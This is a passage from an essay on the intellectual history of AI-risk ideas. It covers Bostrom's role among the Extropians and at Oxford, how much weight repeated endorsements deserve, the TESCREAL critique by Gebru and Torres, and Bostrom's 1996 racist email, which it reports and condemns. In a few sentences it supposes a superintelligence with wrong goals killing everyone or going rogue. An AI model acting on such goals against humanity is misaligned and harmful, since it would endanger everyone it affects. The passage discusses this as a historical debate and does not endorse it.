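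The best argument that the choice is false is that one work can both originate and legitimize an idea. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom developed his earlier remarks into the orthogonality thesis and defended it in a peer-reviewed philosophy journal. If being the first to build an idea into a theory counts as originating it, he did both in that paper. The argument does not apply to the intelligence explosion, which Good had described before Bostrom was born.

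Philosophers of science draw a similar distinction. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Reichenbach observed that real thinking is vague, fluctuates and often skips steps. He left the description of it to psychologists. Epistemologists, who study knowledge, instead build a "rational reconstruction", the chain of reasoning that ought to lead from the starting point to the conclusion. Reichenbach compared the difference to that between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how he presents it to the public. He called the two settings the context of discovery and the context of justification. Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, says the idea is much older than these names.

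Calling the Extropians list Bostrom's context of discovery and Oxford his context of justification would misuse both terms. Justification in Reichenbach's sense depends on reasons, whereas people can legitimize an idea through a famous publisher or a title. Reichenbach noted that astronomers are often musical and mostly belong to the bourgeoisie, and he left such facts to sociologists because they are not part of the content of astronomy. An author's employer is the same kind of fact. An argument can therefore be well justified even if hardly anyone takes it seriously, and a prestigious institution can legitimize a bad one.

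Bostrom was also trying to justify his ideas on the mailing list. When he told Yudkowsky that recognising what is good differs from wanting to do it, he was giving reasons to an audience that argued back. The discovery happened earlier, in his head or perhaps in a notebook, and no archive contains it. His papers also try to justify his ideas, but more thoroughly than his posts.

Bostrom's later papers did more than reconstruct his posts. Reichenbach thought that a reconstruction must stay tied to the original thinking, and that its readers feel they finally understand what they had been thinking all along. Part of the 2012 paper fits this description, because it gives a clearer statement of the gap between knowing and wanting. But Bostrom had also changed the argument, since he no longer assumed that a superintelligence would recognise good and bad.

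Reichenbach's example of a mathematician supports one part of the case for a false choice. The mathematician both discovers a theorem and proves it to others, although discovering and proving are different activities. Bostrom likewise fits both categories, but we can often classify a particular contribution of his as originating an idea or legitimizing one.

### One philosopher or many?

The question of whether academic philosophers originated AI risk ideas is about a group, and Bostrom is one member of it. If someone claims that no philosopher ever both originated and legitimized these ideas, a single counterexample would refute the claim. A more sensible claim is that philosophers mostly legitimized what others had thought of, which could be true even if Bostrom is an exception.

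Other philosophers' relations to the transhumanists varied. Leslie had no evident connection with them. David Chalmers, in Goertzel's view, made familiar arguments about the Singularity more exact, and Mark Walker edited the WTA's journal. Three people are too few to support a general rule about the part philosophers played.

Sociologists have a theory about groups like this. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, studied how such movements emerge, gain prestige and become stable. By a scientific or intellectual movement they mean a collective effort to pursue a research programme or a way of thinking "in the face of resistance" from other scholars. People who only extend what their colleagues already accept don't need a movement. Frickel and Gross made four general claims:

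| Claim | The case of AI risk |
|---|---|
| A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status thinkers are unhappy with the main trends of the day | Poor fit: Bostrom was a student and Yudkowsky had no academic post |
| It is more likely to succeed with access to key resources, such as money, jobs and prestige | Good fit: James Martin's gift paid for FHI's first years |
| It does better with more places where members can meet possible recruits | Good fit: the mailing lists, FHI's conferences and its blog |
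| Its success depends on presenting ideas in ways that address the concerns of people in the field | Good fit: Bostrom put nuclear war first in his 2002 abstract |

Frickel and Gross's theory is better at explaining how people legitimized AI risk than how the idea began. The theory describes what makes a movement more likely, not what every movement needs, so this gap doesn't refute it. But the gap suggests that origination and legitimization had different causes, which is a reason to keep both words.

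Muehlhauser interviewed Frickel in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014) for the website of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, which Muehlhauser then ran. Frickel said that scientists like to believe the best new ideas drive science, but that this was largely mistaken. He thought ideas succeed when their champions build networks and alliances, and called new ideas "necessary but insufficient" to explain the result. A successful movement therefore needs people to have ideas and people to organise support, though they may be the same people. When Muehlhauser asked who might use such research, Frickel suggested academics who want to change the direction of their field. The interview appeared in July 2014, the year *Superintelligence* was published, so at least one person working on AI risk was interested in how intellectual movements succeed.

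*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog post about Frickel and Gross's theory, objects that they generalise about the conditions that favour movements but say little about how particular institutions and networks changed particular ideas. This limitation is serious here because we can know that money helps movements without knowing whether FHI's money changed the argument about AI or only made more people listen to it.

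Gleiberman argues that transhumanists used "inoculation", meaning that they admitted the dangers of their favourite technologies in advance to protect the whole project from attack. She cites a 2002 strategy document in which James Hughes advised transhumanists to stress safety and fairness if they wanted public support.

The dates count against this as an account of where the fear of AI came from. Bostrom warned about a malicious AI in 1996, on a list where nearly everyone already liked technology and there was no hostile public to reassure. When he wrote for outsiders in 1998, he left AI out of his section on extinction. Someone who wanted to use the danger as an inoculation would have done the opposite. He also circulated his paper on existential risks by May 2001, before Hughes gave his advice. Gleiberman is more persuasive about how people used the idea afterwards. A sincere worry can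 also be good publicity, and an organisation that promises to make AI safe can appeal to donors who would never pay for cryonics.

### Were the two circles ever separate?

The argument from two memberships depends on the Extropians and academic philosophers being separate communities, but they overlapped. Max More, the leading Extropian, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the 1980s and took a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California in 1995. The Extropians also recommended a book by the academic philosopher Paul Churchland to newcomers. If philosophers were among the Extropians from the start, academic philosophers could hardly have legitimized ideas from somewhere else.

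This objection weakens the argument but supports its conclusion. Bostrom would no longer be a special case, since More and Walker had similar backgrounds. But the choice between originating and legitimizing would look even more doubtful, because people could not credit an idea to "the philosophers" or "the transhumanists" without first deciding which group a philosophically trained transhumanist belonged to.

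Bostrom's 2005 history of transhumanism shows how hard it is to sort people in this way. It covers the movement in a part called "The growth of grassroots" and scholarly work in the next, "The academic frontier". Bostrom appears in both, first as a founder of the WTA and then as the person who introduced the concept of existential risk. Hanson and Walker are also in both. Max More, who has a doctorate, appears only in the grassroots part, while Yudkowsky, who left high school, is among the academics as "an independent scholar". Good's intelligence explosion is in neither, because it comes in an earlier part on future technologies.

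Bostrom had just placed work on existential risks on the academic frontier. Within a few pages, in the next part, on politics, he described the same work as a central preoccupation of "some transhumanists", and named Drexler, Yudkowsky and himself. His headings separate activities, such as founding organisations and writing papers, better than they separate people.

Bostrom had a stake in how this history was told. *R5* (2023), a reader's notes on Frickel and Gross's article, describes how movements gain legitimacy partly by telling their own history. Bostrom traced transhumanism back to Renaissance humanism and the Enlightenment, and argued that it probably has at least as much in common with John Stuart Mill as with Nietzsche. A founder who wanted academic respectability had good reason to choose Mill and to put his friends' work under an academic heading. Bostrom's history may still be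 accurate, but it is weak evidence that other academics saw Yudkowsky as one of them.

The best reply to the objection is that people with the same training can have different audiences. More's doctorate did not lead philosophers to discuss transhumanism. Two years after he received it, students were still telling Bostrom that their professors thought the subject was science fiction.

*Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (Burt, 2004) gives a way to describe this using structural holes, which are gaps between groups whose members seldom exchange information. People within a group tend to think alike, so someone with contacts on both sides of a gap sees more options and can combine them. Burt tested this by asking supply-chain managers at a large American electronics company for their best idea for improving its supply chain. Two senior managers rated the answers. Managers whose contacts came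 from separate groups were more likely to offer an idea, and the senior managers were less likely to dismiss it.

On average, these managers had worked for the company for 18 years and had known their contacts for eight, but the gaps between their groups had not closed. Similarly, having a few philosophers on a mailing list would not necessarily have brought philosophy departments and transhumanists into conversation. The circles shared some members, but there could still have been a gap for Bostrom to cross.

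Ideas did not automatically cross the gap between groups, either. Burt also asked the managers whom they had talked to about their idea, and they mostly named colleagues who were already close to them. In 36 per cent of cases they named the contact at the very centre of their network. Burt concluded that they were showing competence and entertaining familiar colleagues more than trying to change the business. Bostrom similarly presented and published his idea of existential risk among transhumanists and nanotechnology enthusiasts at first. He also belonged to academic philosophy, but for some time that did little to spread the idea there.

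### What else can someone do with an idea?

Even if no one could both originate and legitimize an idea, these would not be the only ways to contribute to it. Someone can also improve an idea that others have already stated and the audience already accepts. Bostrom did this with his argument that a machine would keep its goals. His later versions include more exceptions and have fewer flaws than the one he gave the Extropians.

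Bostrom was also good at organizing ideas. Ough writes that he "would turn roiling, nebulous concepts into categories", and compares him to a cartographer. For example, Bostrom classified existential risks, most of which were already familiar individually. Sandberg, whom Ough quotes, described a similar approach at FHI. The institute looked for a neglected topic, worked on it "in the sheltered FHI greenhouse" until other researchers could join in, and then moved on to the next. Developing a field this way is different from originating its ideas, but it is also more than legitimizing them.

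Carrying an idea from one group to another is a further possibility. Burt distinguishes four ways of doing this, and Bostrom's career has an example of each:

- **Telling each group about the other's concerns.** Bostrom's website of 1997 gave students transhumanist material that they could show their professors.
- **Transferring a practice.** The WTA's journal adopted peer review from universities.
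- **Drawing an analogy.** Bostrom argued that markets neglect extinction for the same reason that they neglect other benefits people enjoy without paying.
- **Combining elements from both.** His concept of existential risk joined philosophers' interest in human extinction to the transhumanist fear of losing a posthuman future.

The fourth can produce something new, so carrying ideas sometimes becomes originating them. *Democratising Risk*, a critical study of existential risk studies, finds a similar mixture in the field's founding approach, naming transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism as the main beliefs behind it. Total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, comes from academic ethics, so neither community supplied all of these beliefs.

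Burt calls this kind of creativity "an import-export business", because an idea that is ordinary in one group can be a valuable insight in another. Ough describes something similar in Bostrom's joint work with Yudkowsky, which he says symbolised the entry of Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas into academia. That process had begun by 2008, with Yudkowsky's chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

Burt goes further and argues that the source of an idea no longer matters, only its value to the people who receive it. This makes sense for a company that wants a better supply chain, but it doesn't help Clemmensen, who got little credit for his early warning. Burt also measured which ideas two senior managers at one company liked. He points out that networks don't act, so a person's position can't by itself cause good ideas.

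The choice between "originated" and "legitimized" is false whether "originate" has a narrow or a broad definition. If only the first person to state an idea originates it, most of Bostrom's work fits neither option. If being the first to argue for an idea or to build it into a theory also counts, then much of his developing and classifying is originating, but the two options overlap more, because a new theory in a philosophy journal can originate and legitimize at once.

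The question is more reasonable if people mean it as one about emphasis, in the way that someone might ask whether Dickens was mainly a novelist. Then it can have an answer, though not the same one for every idea:

| Idea | Bostrom's main part |
|---|---|
| Existential risk | Originated and legitimized: he defined it, then won it an academic audience |
| Singleton | Originated: he named and defined it, though Cade had predicted one version |
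| Orthogonality thesis | Developed and legitimized: he generalised an old distinction and defended it to philosophers |
| Intelligence explosion | Legitimized: Good had stated it decades earlier |

The entry for orthogonality is the most debatable. Hume and Good had each separated intelligence or reason from good motives in some way, so on the narrow definition Bostrom did not originate the idea. But neither had claimed that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Someone who thinks this general claim is the real idea could fairly write "originated" instead.

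## Does the overlap make the arguments more or less trustworthy?

Who first had an idea, or who made it respectable, does not show whether it is true. Yet because Bostrom belonged to both groups, some people think the agreement of Oxford researchers confirms what the Extropians said about AI risk, while others think the Extropian past discredits what the Oxford researchers wrote.

### Did Oxford confirm what the Extropians said?

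A reader might give a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that advanced AI is a grave danger. She then learns that a group of well-informed futurists endorses the claim. She thinks such people are three times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false, so she should multiply her odds by 3, which gives 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. Then she hears that researchers at Oxford agree. If she rates their judgement just as highly, and it is independent of the futurists', she should multiply by 3 again, which gives 9 to 9, or 50 per cent.

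Suppose the claim is false and the futurists accepted it by mistake. If the researchers are independent, the futurists' mistake doesn't make them any more likely to accept it too. But if they are the same people a few years later, even in a different workplace, whatever misled them the first time will probably mislead them again. The reader has then heard one opinion twice and should stay at 25 per cent.

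| Second endorsement | Multiplies the odds by | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merely repeats the first | 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Partly independent | 1.5 | 4.5 to 9 | 33% |
| Fully independent | 3 | 9 to 9 | 50% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but FHI was clearly far from fully independent. Critical Posthumanism, an online encyclopaedia, names six people whom the Extropians' list helped bring together: Bostrom, Sandberg, Finney, Hanson, Goertzel and Yudkowsky. All but Goertzel later worked for FHI, held a title there or wrote for its blog. Recruitment reduced independence further, because someone who found the subject absurd was unlikely to apply to FHI. Even researchers who had never heard of the Extropians were therefore not a random sample of clever people.

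Still, 25 per cent may be slightly too low, because people can change their minds, as Yudkowsky did. Bostrom had sixteen years between his argument with Hanson and *The Superintelligent Will* to reconsider. He gave up some of his earlier assumptions but kept the conclusion, which is some evidence for it. Hanson was connected with both communities and continued to doubt that one AI would leave the rest behind, so membership did not guarantee agreement.

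The later converts are harder to weigh as evidence. People of Color in Tech (2023) quoted the computer scientist Timnit Gebru complaining that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had written about "rogue AI" while "prominently citing people like Nick Bostrom". If Bengio took the idea from Bostrom, he did not discover it independently. But his agreement could still be evidence for it, just as a mathematician's verdict on a colleague's proof is valuable if she would have noticed an error. Bengio knows far more than Bostrom about how neural networks learn, and he could have rejected the argument for reasons that Bostrom had missed, but the citation does not show how carefully he checked it.

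### What did referees and outside critics add?

Hanson, Brown and Yudkowsky often replied to Bostrom on the mailing lists with criticism within a day, and few referees are as quick or as blunt. But the lists lacked people who doubted that superintelligence was possible at all, and nobody on them could make an author revise an argument before others saw it.

Academic publishing exposed the arguments to outside critics and referees, though it had begun to do so before Bostrom reached Oxford. The commentators in *Futures* raised doubts that few Extropians shared, and three referees reviewed *The Superintelligent Will*. But referees mostly judge whether a paper is competent and worth publishing. Philosophy journals regularly publish papers that contradict each other, so the referees' approval can't show that the orthogonality thesis is true.

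Publication also gives critics something definite to attack, but they were slow to do it in academic journals. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026), an article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, says that scepticism has had "limited rigorous treatment in academic literature" despite the media coverage. It appeared twelve years after *Superintelligence* and reconstructs three sceptical arguments so that people can assess them properly. One is the Distraction Argument, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Even if this is right, it is a reason to talk less about extinction, but it doesn't make extinction less likely.

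*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed the tacit assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI. Readers of *Superintelligence* in 2014 had little such scrutiny to rely on, although people might have expected an Oxford post to attract it automatically.

### The critique by Gebru and Torres

In 2024, Gebru, who works on algorithmic bias, and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known attack on the origins of these ideas, a paper called "The TESCREAL Bundle". The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want to spread through the universe and re-engineer it, rationalists belong to a community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build artificial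 general intelligence (AGI) rests on values "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century", according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR.

Bostrom was one of the reasons for the acronym. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between the two, Torres calls him a "neo-eugenicist" and says he was connected with nearly everything on the list. Repeating those connections each time they mentioned him had made their draft unmanageable.

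Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, gives a summary of the paper, from which one can reconstruct the argument:

1. Following Francis Galton, the first eugenicists wanted to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children.
2. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism.
3. In the 1990s a second wave of eugenicists hoped to use genetic engineering and other technologies to improve people within a single generation.
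4. The seven ideologies descend from or are closely tied to transhumanism, share many members, and have kept discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ.
5. These ideologies drive the race to build AGI, which their followers expect to bring either utopia or doom.

Gebru and Torres conclude that the race itself is unsafe. Engineers can't design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has defined what it is for. Companies that talk about existential risk can also present themselves as protectors of humanity while avoiding responsibility for harming people now. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with well-defined purposes instead.

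This is mainly an argument about why people are building AGI. Someone could accept every step and still believe AGI might kill everyone. They might even take the history as another reason to stop building it. Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky also supports a moratorium and wants it to be indefinite.

Torres has since defended the acronym as "a term of intellectual history". Some of the links in Torres's essay *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* are quite specific. For instance, Yudkowsky, Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, which helped DeepMind get its first money from Thiel. Torres also argues that nobody can explain the race to build superintelligence without mentioning all seven ideologies. That argument works much better for the race than for the warnings,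 because Good's warning of 1959 came almost thirty years before the first issue of *Extropy*.

Torres's account of existential risk is also only partly right. Torres said at the Truthdig event that Bostrom first defined the concept in terms of transhumanism and added utilitarian considerations a year later. But only Bostrom's classification of the risks depended on transhumanist ideas, not his basic definition.

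### Do bad origins make an argument bad?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is an unreliable source of chemical ideas, but chemists have good evidence that benzene does have a ring structure.

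*Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, accuses Torres of this fallacy. It points out that the political philosopher John Rawls supported eugenics too, yet nobody concludes that all his ideas, or all the ideas that grew out of them, are worthless. The post also objects to the bundle itself, because anyone can discredit a view by grouping it with worse ones. A critic of democracy, for example, could group it with fascism and communism because all three claim to represent the people.

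The objection works against anyone who infers "AI is not dangerous" directly from "eugenicists developed transhumanism". It works less well against Gebru and Torres, who also claim that discriminatory attitudes persist among people now building AI and affect the products. Answering that claim would require evidence about the present. The bundle's members read each other, hired each other and shared a mailing list, so it isn't like the arbitrary set that *Against TESCREALISM* compares it to.

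A better reply is that ideas can lose the features that made their first versions objectionable. *Response to Torres' “The Case Against Longtermism”* concedes that many criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argues that the newer formulations by Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and others don't have the same problems. Ord worked at FHI, so his agreement with Bostrom is no more independent than Sandberg's. But if his version of the argument has different premises, critics still have to examine them.

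If unattractive origins were enough to refute a position, they might also refute the critics' own. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* argues that what Gebru and Torres say about utopia and apocalypse echoes theological debates of the early and middle twentieth century about Christian beliefs in a coming golden age.

Some opponents of the acronym share much of its authors' politics. James Hughes, the sociologist who had reorganised the WTA, and the postdoctoral researcher Eli Sennesh wrote an article defending "left futurism" against what they called conspiracy theories. In July 2025 they were guests on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, where they explained their objections to the term. Hughes has a personal stake in the answer because he has been a transhumanist organiser for decades, but his long quarrel with the libertarians shows that transhumanists never agreed on one political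 programme.

Brennan gives the most balanced reply. Brennan can grant that the bundle exists and still deny that it settles anything, and accepts that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley seldom state. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to accelerate it, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan's main point is that longtermists and Torres disagree about facts. If AI might drive humanity extinct within thirty years, people should worry about it whatever they think of transhumanism, and if it won't, longtermists should worry about something else.

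### When do origins matter?

Someone who can check every step of an argument has little need to know who wrote it. Most people can't do this for arguments about AI, so they rely partly on the judgement of researchers who have studied it. The researchers' history then matters, because it can affect which topics they choose, what they assume and what they stand to gain.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examine which topics AI safety research covers. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central. Eleven per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro connect this neglect with the intellectual roots that Gebru and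 Torres described.

This result comes partly from how Silva and Oduro classified the papers. They assigned each paper to exactly one field, and they defined ethics research as including work on discrimination and safety research as work on highly capable systems, so a paper about racial bias would normally count as ethics. Their finding that only 3 of 254 race-focused papers described racial harm in safety terms is more informative, because it concerns the words researchers use. Even so, a field can neglect important problems and still be right about the one it studies, so the evidence bears on whether AI risk deserves so large a share of attention, not on whether the risk is real.

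Shared assumptions are a more serious problem for the arguments. Years of debate among the Extropians hardly tested their common belief that superintelligence was possible. They also shared values, which affect the policies people will tolerate. Someone who thinks the worst thing about extinction is the loss of trillions of future posthumans will tolerate different policies from someone who mainly wants the people now alive to survive. A reader who rejects the transhumanist values can still accept that an AI with the wrong goals could kill everybody, since that claim does not depend on any view about posthumans.

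Financial interests are easier to identify. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how companies and investors present AGI as an ethical obligation, sometimes as a response to the dangers they themselves talk about. This may explain why a company repeats a warning in 2025, but it can't explain why Bostrom gave one in 1996, when he was a student with no financial interest in giving it. He acquired one later, because FHI depended on donors who worried about existential risk.

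Sceptics have interests as well. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* comes from Mechanize, an AI company that would not welcome a halt to AI research. It criticises the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, objecting that they rely on parables and "vague theoretical arguments" instead of evidence. The company's interest is a reason to check the book to see whether Mechanize describes it fairly, but not a reason to ignore the objection.

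Critics of AI risk also need to be careful when they count endorsements. Silva and Oduro cite Gebru and Torres for the history of the seven ideologies, and so does Critical Posthumanism, so the three sources are not independent confirmations of that history. Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers, however, is new evidence.

### The 1996 email

Bostrom sent the email while he was a student in London, in a discussion on the Extropians list about offensive ways of communicating. He wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, said he liked that sentence and thought it was true, and used a racial slur. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reported the email in January 2023, after Bostrom had published it himself.

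In his apology of 9 January, Bostrom said he had heard that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material, and that he feared "smear campaigns". He called the email disgusting, repudiated it completely and said he had already apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He called unequal access to education, food and health care deeply unfair and said it caused some differences in cognitive ability. He wrote that he was no expert on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, and would leave that debate to others. He denied supporting eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured wide choice for parents who use genetic screening, including for some enhancements.

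Many readers disliked the apology almost as much as the email. Several posts on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site, were about it, including titotal's "Does EA understand how to apologize for things?" In another, *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”*, Habiba Banu called it "defensively couched" because it emphasized the email's age. One commenter replied that the critics were in effect asking Bostrom to lie about his view of ambiguous evidence. But he could have been clearer without lying. He wrote that the email did not accurately represent his views "then or now", but did not explain why he had said in it that he believed the sentence.

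Oxford opened an inquiry. A spokesperson told Cherwell that the university and the philosophy faculty condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible", and a student said it had "tainted" her time there. Bostrom later added an extract from the outcome, dated 10 August 2023, to his apology. The investigators wrote that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that they believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom chose the extract, but its wording is clear. It concerns his character and doesn't address his work on AI.

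The email does not mention AI, and none of the main arguments about dangerous AI depends on it. Bostrom's argument that a clever machine could have bad goals does not require ranking human groups. By "intelligence" he meant skill in pursuing goals, not an IQ score. Even extreme bigotry on his part would not change the chance that a superintelligence would try to use the atoms in human bodies.

Bostrom's work on existential risk as a whole is a different matter. Vice pointed out that he listed "dysgenic pressures" among the threats, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children than more intelligent people. This is an old eugenic worry, and it is fair to ask why it was on the list. Bostrom did not consider it urgent in his 2002 paper, because he expected genetic engineering and other developments to overtake it. Removing the item would not change what he wrote about AI, but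 its inclusion supports Gebru and Torres's claim that some of the eugenicists' concerns survived among transhumanists.

The affair also bears on how well the mailing list tested its members' ideas. People who read such messages about themselves had good reason to leave or never join, and the list lost any objections they might have made to the arguments about AI.
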